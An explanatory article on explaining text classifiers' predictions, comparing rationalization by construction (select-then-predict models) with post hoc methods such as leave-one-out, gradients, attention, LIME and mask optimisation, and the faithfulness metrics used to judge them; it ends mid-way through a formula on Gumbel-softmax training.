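# Rationalization by construction versus post hoc explanation in natural language processing

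## Two ways to explain a text model's prediction

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. One of its most common tools is the text classifier, a model that reads text and outputs a label, such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. Most modern classifiers are large neural networks, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a text got a particular label. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain each prediction, and one popular kind of explanation identifies the words that mattered.

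Take a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews positive or negative, and this invented review:

> Saw it at the festival. The first hour drags, but the acting is superb.

The classifier outputs "positive", and the explanation might be the three words "acting is superb". A subset of the input words that serves as the explanation of a prediction is called a *rationale*. It can be written as a *mask*, a list with a one for each word in the rationale and a zero for every other word. The review has fourteen words, so the mask here is eleven zeros followed by three ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer the word "highlight" because "rationale" suggests that a model has human reasons, but "rationale" has remained in use.

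Rationales come from two families of methods. *Post hoc explanation* starts with an ordinary classifier already trained on full texts. A separate procedure then works out which words mattered, for instance by deleting words and measuring how the output changes. We write x for the text and f(x) for the classifier's output. We call f the *unconstrained model* because it receives all fourteen words and any combination of them may affect the result.

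*Rationalization by construction* changes the model itself. Its standard form is the select-then-predict model, which has two parts. A *selector*, s, reads the full text and outputs a mask. A *predictor*, p, receives only the words that the mask lets through, and outputs the label. The whole *constrained model* computes

p(s(x) ⊙ x)

where ⊙ means multiplying each word by its entry in the mask, so that every word with a zero disappears. If s selects the last three words of the review, p has to decide between positive and negative on "acting is superb" and nothing else.

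Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed this design for neural text models in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They required a rationale to be short and to be enough on its own to reach nearly the same prediction as the full text. In their example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its looks, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector learns which words to pick while the predictor learns to use them, and both learn from the ratings alone, without any phrases marked in advance.

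The design is attractive because it guarantees that a word blocked by the mask, such as "festival", does not reach p, however complicated p is. But s still receives the word, which may influence the selection. The design also assumes that some subset of the words is enough to determine the label. That is reasonable for film reviews and much less so elsewhere, as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. In one of their examples, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The right answer is "have fun", but no selection of words from the question supplies the missing step, that eating with friends is usually fun.

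### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two criteria for judging a rationale that earlier work had often treated as one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the rationale with the words that human annotators marked.

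A rationale for the review can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose that people who go to film festivals mostly write glowing reviews, and that f has learned this pattern from its training data. It outputs "positive" largely because of the word "festival". The rationale "acting is superb" is then plausible because any reader would accept it, but unfaithful because it misdescribes the classifier. The rationale "festival" is faithful but implausible. It looks like a mistake because the classifier is making one, which a developer would want to know about.

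Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people should not be involved in judging faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's inner workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

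In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) showed people snippets of film reviews and asked them to guess the label. People guessed right 92% of the time with passages picked by the best version of the researchers' own select-then-predict system, and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. They also rated the random passages almost as readable (3.80 against 3.88 on a five-point scale). A passage from a film review tends to sound like a reason for the verdict, even when it is picked at random.

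### Faithful to which model?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the model f whose output it explains.

Suppose that f and a select-then-predict model both label the festival review positive, and that the selector picks "acting is superb". Those three words are a faithful account of the predictor p's input, but not of f's prediction, which relied on "festival". Whether a rationale is faithful therefore depends on the model, even when the text, label and rationale are the same.

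In a system called FRESH, Jain and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to compute an importance score for each word. They then cut each text down to its highest-scoring words and train a second classifier on these snippets. Even if the scores misrepresent how the first classifier works, the snippets are faithful with respect to the second classifier because they are its only input.

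Two models can agree on nearly every prediction while using different information. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that this does not follow. COMPAS may use only things like age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. The linear model could then reproduce the scores quite well using race, even though COMPAS does not use it.

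### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Since nobody can observe the "true reasoning" of a neural network directly, researchers measure faithfulness by proxy. The two commonest proxies come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators have marked the evidence for each label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, ask what happens to a prediction when the model sees only the rationale, and what happens when it sees everything except the rationale. Let r be the rationale, and let P(t) be the probability that the model, on reading some text t, assigns to the label it predicted for the full text x. Then:

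sufficiency = P(x) − P(r)

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone preserves the prediction, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the rationale weakens the prediction. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its decision.

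Here are the two scores for two rationales of the festival review. All the probabilities are invented.

| Text that f reads | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| The full review | 0.92 |
| Only "acting is superb" | 0.90 |
| The review without "acting is superb" | 0.85 |
| Only "festival" | 0.70 |
| The review without "festival" | 0.40 |

For "acting is superb", sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. For "festival", sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52.

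The plausible rationale scores better on sufficiency, and "festival" scores clearly better on comprehensiveness. The three words of praise are enough to support the label, but f hardly needs them because it can also predict "positive" from the rest of the text. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes the same pattern in explanations of multilingual models and therefore recommends reading the two scores together. Shanklin and colleagues prove that in at least one case the two measures rank the same two explanations in opposite order. When that happens, the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is rated more faithful.

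Deleting every word of a review except "festival" also creates an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike the texts f was trained on. The 0.70 in the table may reflect how f handles strange fragments as much as how it treats that word in a real review.

Measurements on real models also show the gap between faithfulness and plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier on film reviews and scored the reviews' words in several ways. Attention weights, which are numbers the network itself computes when it combines words, matched the human marks better than LIME, a post hoc method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Attention scored 0.417 on this measure, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, so it apparently reflected the classifier more faithfully even though it matched the human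 marks barely better than chance.

Claims based on proxy measures of faithfulness need hedging because the proxies are easy to game. The 2023 paper *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* reports an add-on procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.13 to 0.61 on a dataset of medical trial reports, while the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim their metrics were the best possible, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question. It is still open, according to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

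### The case for each family

Rudin makes the best-known case for building models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the same model, making the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person affected can't know whether theirs is one of them.

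Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less well, which is the usual objection to them. Her evidence includes a list of three if-then rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences, yet predicts rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs. She concedes that interpretable models take more work and expertise to build, but thinks this effort is small compared with the consequences of a flawed decision. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

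Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or debt. It is weaker for text, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that transparent models historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, although they think newer designs are closing the gap. They count a model as interpretable by design if its interpretable parts are used to compute the output, so that changing those parts changes the output. A select-then-predict model meets this definition because the mask determines what p receives. It is still much less transparent than a list of three rules, because s and p are usually both neural networks and only the channel between them can be inspected.

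Advocates of post hoc explanation start from the models that people already use. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) identifies the appeal of a method that works on any finished model, which is that nobody has to give up accuracy to use it. Insurers and lenders mostly adopt off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and consider explanation later, and many have no staff who could build a competitive interpretable model. If explanations are available only for specially built models, most deployed models will have none.

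Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate explanations. He argues that science regularly progresses through simplifications, and that an imperfect explanation of a model can suggest a hypothesis to test by experiment. This seems right for a biologist with a laboratory, but it offers less to someone contesting a refused loan, because no later experiment will check whether the stated reason was the real one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the moderate opposing view that post hoc methods can succeed but cannot guarantee success, because the model was not trained to support them.

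Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, think that neither approach has achieved faithfulness. They object that interpretability by design usually covers only part of the model. Attention weights, once treated as a built-in explanation because they appear to show which words matter, apply to internal representations that earlier layers have already mixed together, so a high weight at the position of "superb" may reflect information from "festival". Jacovi and Goldberg had argued four years earlier that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as post hoc methods. DeYoung and colleagues had treated select-then-predict models as faithful by construction and reported only how well their rationales agreed with human marks. That is more defensible for a hard mask than for attention, because the predictor p never receives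 a word masked with a zero, but it leaves the behaviour of the selector s unexamined.

Madsen and colleagues cite a repeating cycle as evidence against post hoc explanation. Researchers propose a way to score the importance of words, it looks convincing, and then others show that it fails on some tasks or models, or that it contradicts another method with an equally good claim to be faithful. This history cannot prove that a reliable method will never be found, but they worry that, without guarantees, nobody could recognise one.

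## Explaining a finished model after the fact

A post hoc method starts from a trained classifier f, a text x and the label f gave it. Most methods return a score for every word, and the highest-scoring words become the rationale. The methods differ in how they compute the scores and how much access to f they need.

### How the methods work

The most direct method is to delete a word and run f again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of the i-th word as

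importance(i) = P(x) − P(x without word i)

where P is the probability of the label that f predicted for the full text. For a single word this equals the comprehensiveness score, so "festival" again scores 0.52 in the invented example. This method, known as leave-one-out, needs no access to the inside of f, but it takes an extra run of f for every word.

Gradients can be used to approximate, with less computation, the effect of deleting each word. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. Multiplying each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adding up the results gives the word's score. One forward and one backward pass through f give the scores for the whole text, but computing them requires access to f's parameters. In their experiments, Feng and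 colleagues removed the same words whether they used the approximation or actual deletion to score them.

A gradient describes only very small changes. If f is already almost certain that a review is positive, a slight change to "superb" may have no effect, even though the word mattered a great deal. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by following a straight line from an uninformative baseline b to the real input x:

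score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average gradient for xᵢ at k points along the line

For photographs, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used a black image as b and 25 points. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) used a row of mask tokens, the placeholders that some language models use for hidden words. The points along the line don't correspond to any text, since no word is halfway between "superb" and a placeholder.

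Using attention weights as an explanation takes no extra computation because the network already produces them. In a typical classifier of the late 2010s, an encoder turns each word into a vector h, and the attention layer gives each vector a weight α, where the weights sum to 1. The label depends on the weighted sum α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …, and the weights serve as the word scores. Although the weights are part of the architecture, reading them as word importance is an interpretation added after training.

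LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs f on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts f's probabilities from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its score. LIME only has to query f, though it may do so thousands of times. A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can't fully represent a phrase like "not good", in which one word reverses the effect of the other.

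Researchers can also train a second network to explain a finished model. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used such a method as a baseline and called it POST-EXP. They trained a predictor on full texts and froze it, then trained two selectors, one for "positive" and one for "negative". Each selector learned to pick words that raised the frozen predictor's output for its own label, with penalties for picking too many words or scattering them. Given a new review, each selector produces a mask for its label.

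POST-EXP resembles a select-then-predict model, except that its predictor never adapts to the selected words. Both selectors run on every review, so there is a rationale for "negative" even when the predictor assigns a high probability to "positive". Such a rationale consists of words that would push the predictor towards a label, which need not be the words that led to its prediction.

Chang and colleagues measured how well the rationales matched words marked by people. On Amazon book reviews, POST-EXP did better than the select-then-predict design of Lei and colleagues, with an F1 score of 39.8 against 29.5 (100 is a perfect match). On comments about how a beer feels in the mouth, it did much worse, scoring 29.4 against 47.5. The comparison tested plausibility but not faithfulness.

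*Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to hospital records. It trains a small selector against a frozen predictor, then searches for a set of evidence, such as an hour of vital signs or a few sentences of a radiology report. The search favours small sets that reproduce the predictor's original decision and probability. With as few as five pieces of evidence, the predictor kept over 98% of its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without it.

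That is a strong result on sufficiency, but the predictor in the intensive-care version also receives chest X-ray labels and heart measurements that the search never has to select. The evidence set therefore leaves out some of the predictor's input. A select-then-predict model would have the same gap if some words reached its predictor without passing through the mask.

### What remains unchanged and what remains unknown

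None of these methods changes the parameters of f, so its labels and accuracy stay the same. Someone can also apply a new method years after training, or several methods to the same prediction.

Post hoc methods that score each word do not generally guarantee that the scores reflect how the model computed its output. For a linear model the scores can do this, because each input's contribution is its value times its weight. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, which a single number per word may be unable to describe.

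Suppose f predicts "positive" whenever a review contains "superb" or "wonderful", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, even though deleting both changes the prediction completely. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the same either-or structure to show that two reasonable demands on word scores can conflict. If each score equals the effect of deleting that word alone, the scores don't add up to the effect of deleting both.

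Madsen and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that faithful post hoc importance scores may be impossible in general. In practice, researchers have to test each method on actual models, and good tests are hard to design.

### The attention dispute of 2019

Attention was the first popular explanation of text models to face this kind of scrutiny on a large scale. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained classifiers with a recurrent encoder, which reads a text in order and carries information from word to word, and found that neither expectation held consistently.

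They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On messages about hockey and baseball, its average τ with gradients was only about 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes every word separately, the film-review figure rose to about 0.65. This fits the suspicion that attention is misleading because its weights apply to vectors in which the encoder has already mixed information from different words.

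Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier put a lot of weight on "waste" and output 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. They constructed different weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the verdict was misleading, because an equally good set of weights emphasised a different word.

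Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights inside trained classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes their test as removing items in order of importance and measuring how soon the decision changes. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted importance better than attention alone.

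Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the constructed weights. A trained network computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, while Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and adjusted them freely for one text at a time. This showed that such weights exist, but not that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

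They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by making all the weights equal and retraining. On one set of news stories, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there could hardly have mattered. On hospital notes about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. For some diabetes notes, the attention varied a lot between copies, which makes a deliberately constructed alternative less striking.

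Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the models' attention was less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had constructed. To test whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals, they fed both sets into a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on notes about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

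These experiments weaken the claim that attention is arbitrary, but they don't establish that it is faithful. Weights that help a different network classify reviews may only mark words that are informative about films. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe what the weights capture as a kind of importance that does not depend on the model, whereas faithfulness concerns a particular model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied primarily on experiments. The most defensible reading is that attention can be informative, but its value has to be checked for each model and task.

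### Deleting words creates strange texts

Most tests of post hoc methods delete words and observe how the output of f changes, and some of the methods work the same way. Feng and colleagues used *input reduction* to show that this can go badly wrong. The procedure removes the least important word, recomputes the importance scores, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words that remain are often not the ones a reader would consider important.

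Given a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, one of their models correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By the formula from the ERASER benchmark, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 it would get if the confidence had stayed the same, even though "did" is useless as an explanation.

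The average question about a passage shrank to 2.3 words, and on a sample of questions, this shortening lowered people's F1 from about 81 to 32. When people chose between a reduced text and one with random words removed, they split almost evenly. In another example, the question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. The passage mentioned two teams, so nobody could answer without that word, yet removing it barely changed the model's confidence.

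Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models, which are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. The low score for "Broncos" may even accurately reflect how a bad model behaves. But they also found that importance scores could change drastically as words were removed. In one question, removing one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking that unstable is a poor summary of how the model handled the original question.

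The usual statement of the *out-of-distribution problem* comes from Hooker and colleagues. If a prediction changes after a deletion, it is unclear whether the change came from the loss of evidence or from the strangeness of the new input. Hase and colleagues think this argument is incomplete. They say the cause is clear for a given trained model, because replacing the words changed the output. They object that the size of the change depends on factors unrelated to what the model learned.

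In one thought experiment, BERT, a widely used language model, is trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. The score for the word "superb" is the model's output for that word minus its output for a mask token put in its place: P("superb") − P(mask token). But the mask token never occurred in training with a sentiment label, so the second term depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. Two developers could train on identical data and get different explanations for that reason alone. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but this one does so only partly.

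A faithfulness score depends partly on how words are deleted, a choice that readers are rarely told about. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, including cutting them out, replacing them with mask tokens and setting their embeddings to zero. On short film-review excerpts with random words removed, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens.

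Fine-tuning the model on partly masked texts makes such inputs familiar and changes the scores considerably. For the best of many random rationales on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell from about 56 to 32 points. Some of that drop may reflect real differences between the two models, but Hase and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find deletions that push confidence to an extreme. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so this remedy is not available for a finished one.

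### Retraining and its catch

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the part of every training and test input that a post hoc method scored highest, then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training data. The altered test inputs therefore resemble the data the new model was trained on. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the post hoc method presumably found important information.

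Their experiments on photographs show how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. An image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact pictures, but only 0.5% of the time after 90% of the pixels were removed at random. A new classifier trained on equally damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliarity with such pictures rather than from lost information. Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients identified important pixels no better than random selection, although both had seemed to work without retraining.

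However, ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one we want to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If we delete the word "festival" from every review and retrain the classifier that relied on it, the new classifier can learn from phrases like "acting is superb" instead and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give "festival" a poor score, although it was the faithful explanation of the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing increasing amounts of the input, so that accuracy drops once all the redundant evidence is gone. This helps to detect redundancy, but we still can't tell which of several redundant clues the original model used.

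*GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed image explanations in ways that could not add information about the model, such as blurring, and ROAR scores often went up. A better ROAR score therefore does not prove that an explanation is more faithful, even for images, and it would be risky to assume that the test behaves better on text.

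### Searching for the best mask

Researchers who judge rationales by sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also search directly for masks that score well on these measures. Hase and colleagues tried the crudest version, which generates random masks and keeps the one with the best score. With the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 passes through the model, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This is partly because random search has the unfair advantage of optimising the score used in the comparison. The result also means that a method can get a good sufficiency score without analysing how the model works.

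Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use gradients to search more cleverly. Each word gets a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and the method blends the text x with neutral padding b:

blended text = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

The method adjusts the mask until the blended text strongly supports the label but the complementary text, which keeps what the mask suppressed, does not. Other terms in the objective keep the mask small and encourage neighbouring words to have similar mask values, so that the rationale consists of passages rather than isolated words.

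They tested the method on a BERT classifier for film reviews, with these results:

| Method | Word overlap with human marks | Matching passages | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized mask | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Deletion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients (better variant) | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
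| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

The optimized masks match human marks best, especially for whole passages, without any training on those marks. They also do well on the faithfulness measures, but deletion is slightly ahead on sufficiency and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. Shapley sampling, which adds words in random order and credits each with the change in output, scores best on both measures by a clear margin. Brinner and Zarrieß note that this procedure closely resembles how the two measures are calculated, so its lead is unsurprising.

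The preference for passages seems to make rationales more plausible without making them more faithful on every measure. When Brinner and Zarrieß switched it off, the score for matching passages fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535. The search is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text, and it relies on blended inputs that don't occur in ordinary use. They add noise and smoothing to limit the odd behaviour this can cause, but neither guarantees that f treats a blend as it would treat a real review.

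### Scores that depend on the model

Edin and colleagues use two small linear models to show that even perfectly accurate explanations can get different faithfulness scores. Each model takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs their weighted sum. Model A's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and each weight is exactly its input's true contribution to that output.

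A common version of comprehensiveness removes the inputs one by one, most important first, and averages the drop in output over all the steps:

A: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

B: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

Model B scores higher only because it concentrates on fewer inputs. Real classifiers differ even more. On short reviews, the best possible ranking of the words scored about 0.3 on average for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first model and poor for the second.

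Edin and colleagues therefore search for the lowest and highest scores possible for each model and text, and rescale:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Across twelve language models and five datasets, rescaling often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but had much less effect on the ranking of explanation methods within one model. On longer restaurant and business reviews, for example, Kendall's τ between the sufficiency rankings before and after rescaling was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Comparing LIME with gradients on a single classifier is therefore fairly safe in this respect, but one can't conclude from raw scores that a specially designed model is easier to explain than an ordinary one. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models.

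Some differences between models remained after the correction. For two classifiers trained on film reviews, the best explanation method reached a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one and only 0.44 on the other. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines words in ways that violate the explanation methods' assumptions, such as the assumption that words are independent, but they have not tested this.

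## How a select-then-predict model is built and trained

A select-then-predict model is harder to train than an ordinary classifier because its selector s has to learn from the labels alone which words to keep.

### One review through the model

The selector of Lei and colleagues is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and outputs, for each word, the probability of keeping it. Suppose that for the festival review it outputs 0.7 for "acting", 0.6 for "is", 0.9 for "superb" and 0.1 for each of the other eleven words. (All figures for the festival review in this section are invented.)

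The model then draws a mask at random, keeping each word with its own probability. The chance of keeping exactly "acting is superb" is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.12. This is the most likely mask, but most draws differ from it, for example by adding "festival" or dropping "is". The predictor receives the kept words and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the label is 1 for "positive" and the predictor outputs 0.8, the squared error is 0.04.

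Random draws are useful during training because the model has to try different masks to learn which ones work. After training, most of these models select words deterministically, as Guerreiro and Martins (2021) note in *SPECTRA*.

Choosing each word independently makes it harder to pick out whole phrases. Lei and colleagues therefore also built a selector in which each choice depends on the earlier ones, but the gain was small. In predicting a beer's appearance rating, 96.3% of the words this selector chose came from sentences about appearance, compared with 94.8% for the simpler selector and 80.6% for the most heavily weighted words of an attention model.

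### The training objective

The two networks learn together by minimising a single cost. For a text x with label y and a sampled mask z, it is

cost(z) = (p(z ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches)

where a switch is any place where a kept word stands next to a dropped one. The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second rewards short rationales, and the third rewards rationales made of phrases instead of scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much length and fragmentation matter. Without the length term, s could simply keep the whole text, and the model would become an ordinary classifier.

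The first term compares the prediction with the true label. Training uses no full-text model, so the objective does not steer s towards the words that such a model would use.

Lei and colleagues set λ₁ to around 0.0003 and λ₂ to twice that. With these values, the penalty is 0.0021 for three adjacent words in the middle of a text and 0.0045 for three isolated ones. These penalties are small, as are the errors on this task, where the best full-text model had a mean squared error of 0.0087.

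This version charges for every selected word, so the same proportion of a long text costs more than that of a short one. In their reimplementation, Jain and colleagues work with proportions and charge nothing for length until the rationale exceeds a target share d. For a text of n words:

length excess = max(0, words kept / n − d)

fragmentation = switches / (n − 1)

Take the ten-word text "The first hour drags but the acting is superb throughout" and a target of 20%, which is two words. Here are the penalties for two rationales of three words each, before the multiplication by λ₁ and λ₂:

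| Words kept | Mask | Length excess | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| acting, is, superb | 0000001110 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 2/9 |
| drags, acting, superb | 0001001010 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 6/9 |

Both rationales are one word too long. The first has switches before "acting" and after "superb", while the second has two switches around each of its three words. A run at the end of the text, such as "is superb throughout", has only one switch and a fragmentation of 1/9, so the penalty is slightly lower for runs at the edges of a text.

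This formula does not penalize a rationale shorter than the target, even an empty one. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant that penalizes distance from the target in either direction. In the ten-word text, keeping one word then incurs the same penalty as keeping three.

### Learning through a random choice

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor p because its output changes smoothly with its parameters once the mask is fixed.

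Backpropagation doesn't work for the selector s. If a small change in its parameters raises the probability of keeping "superb" from 0.90 to 0.91, the sampled mask almost always stays the same, and so does the loss. Occasionally the entry for "superb" flips from 0 to 1 and the loss jumps. Neither case gives a usable slope, so the gradient can't pass back through the mask to s.

One could avoid sampling by computing the loss for every possible mask and weighting each loss by its mask's probability. This is feasible for the festival review, which has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 masks, but not for the beer reviews. They average 145 words, and a text of that length has more than 10⁴³ masks.

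Lei and colleagues instead used the approach of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the gradient of the expected cost equals the average, over sampled masks, of

cost(z) × gradient of log π(z)

where π(z) is the probability that s gives to the mask z. The cost enters only as a number, so nothing has to pass backwards through the mask. In effect, training makes expensive masks less likely relative to cheap ones.

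The REINFORCE estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose a text has one word, which s keeps with probability q = 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 if s keeps the word and 0.3 if it doesn't. The expected cost is 0.2q + 0.3(1 − q), which has a slope of −0.1, so raising q lowers the expected cost. But REINFORCE estimates the slope from one sampled outcome at a time. If s keeps the word, the estimate is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which has the wrong sign. If s drops it, the estimate is −0.3/0.5 = −0.6, which is six times too large.

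Subtracting a typical cost, known as a baseline, reduces the noise. With a baseline of 0.25, both estimates in this example become −0.1. But in a real text, the cost also depends on the other words drawn at the same time, and no single baseline can remove that variation. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample.

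The noise affects the finished models. When Jain and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design five times on single sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed, F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. In many of the runs where they searched over values of λ₁ and λ₂, the selector ended up keeping all of the text or none of it. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, attribute such collapses to a strong penalty overpowering the weak signal from REINFORCE.

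#### Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole's own method makes the random choice smooth. Suppose s keeps a word with probability q. The method adds random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to log q and separate noise to log(1 − q). If the first sum is larger, the word stays, and this happens with probability exactly q. The noise doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the only obstacle left is the abrupt step of picking the larger sum. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with

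mask value = exp(A/τ) / (exp(A/τ) + exp(B/τ))

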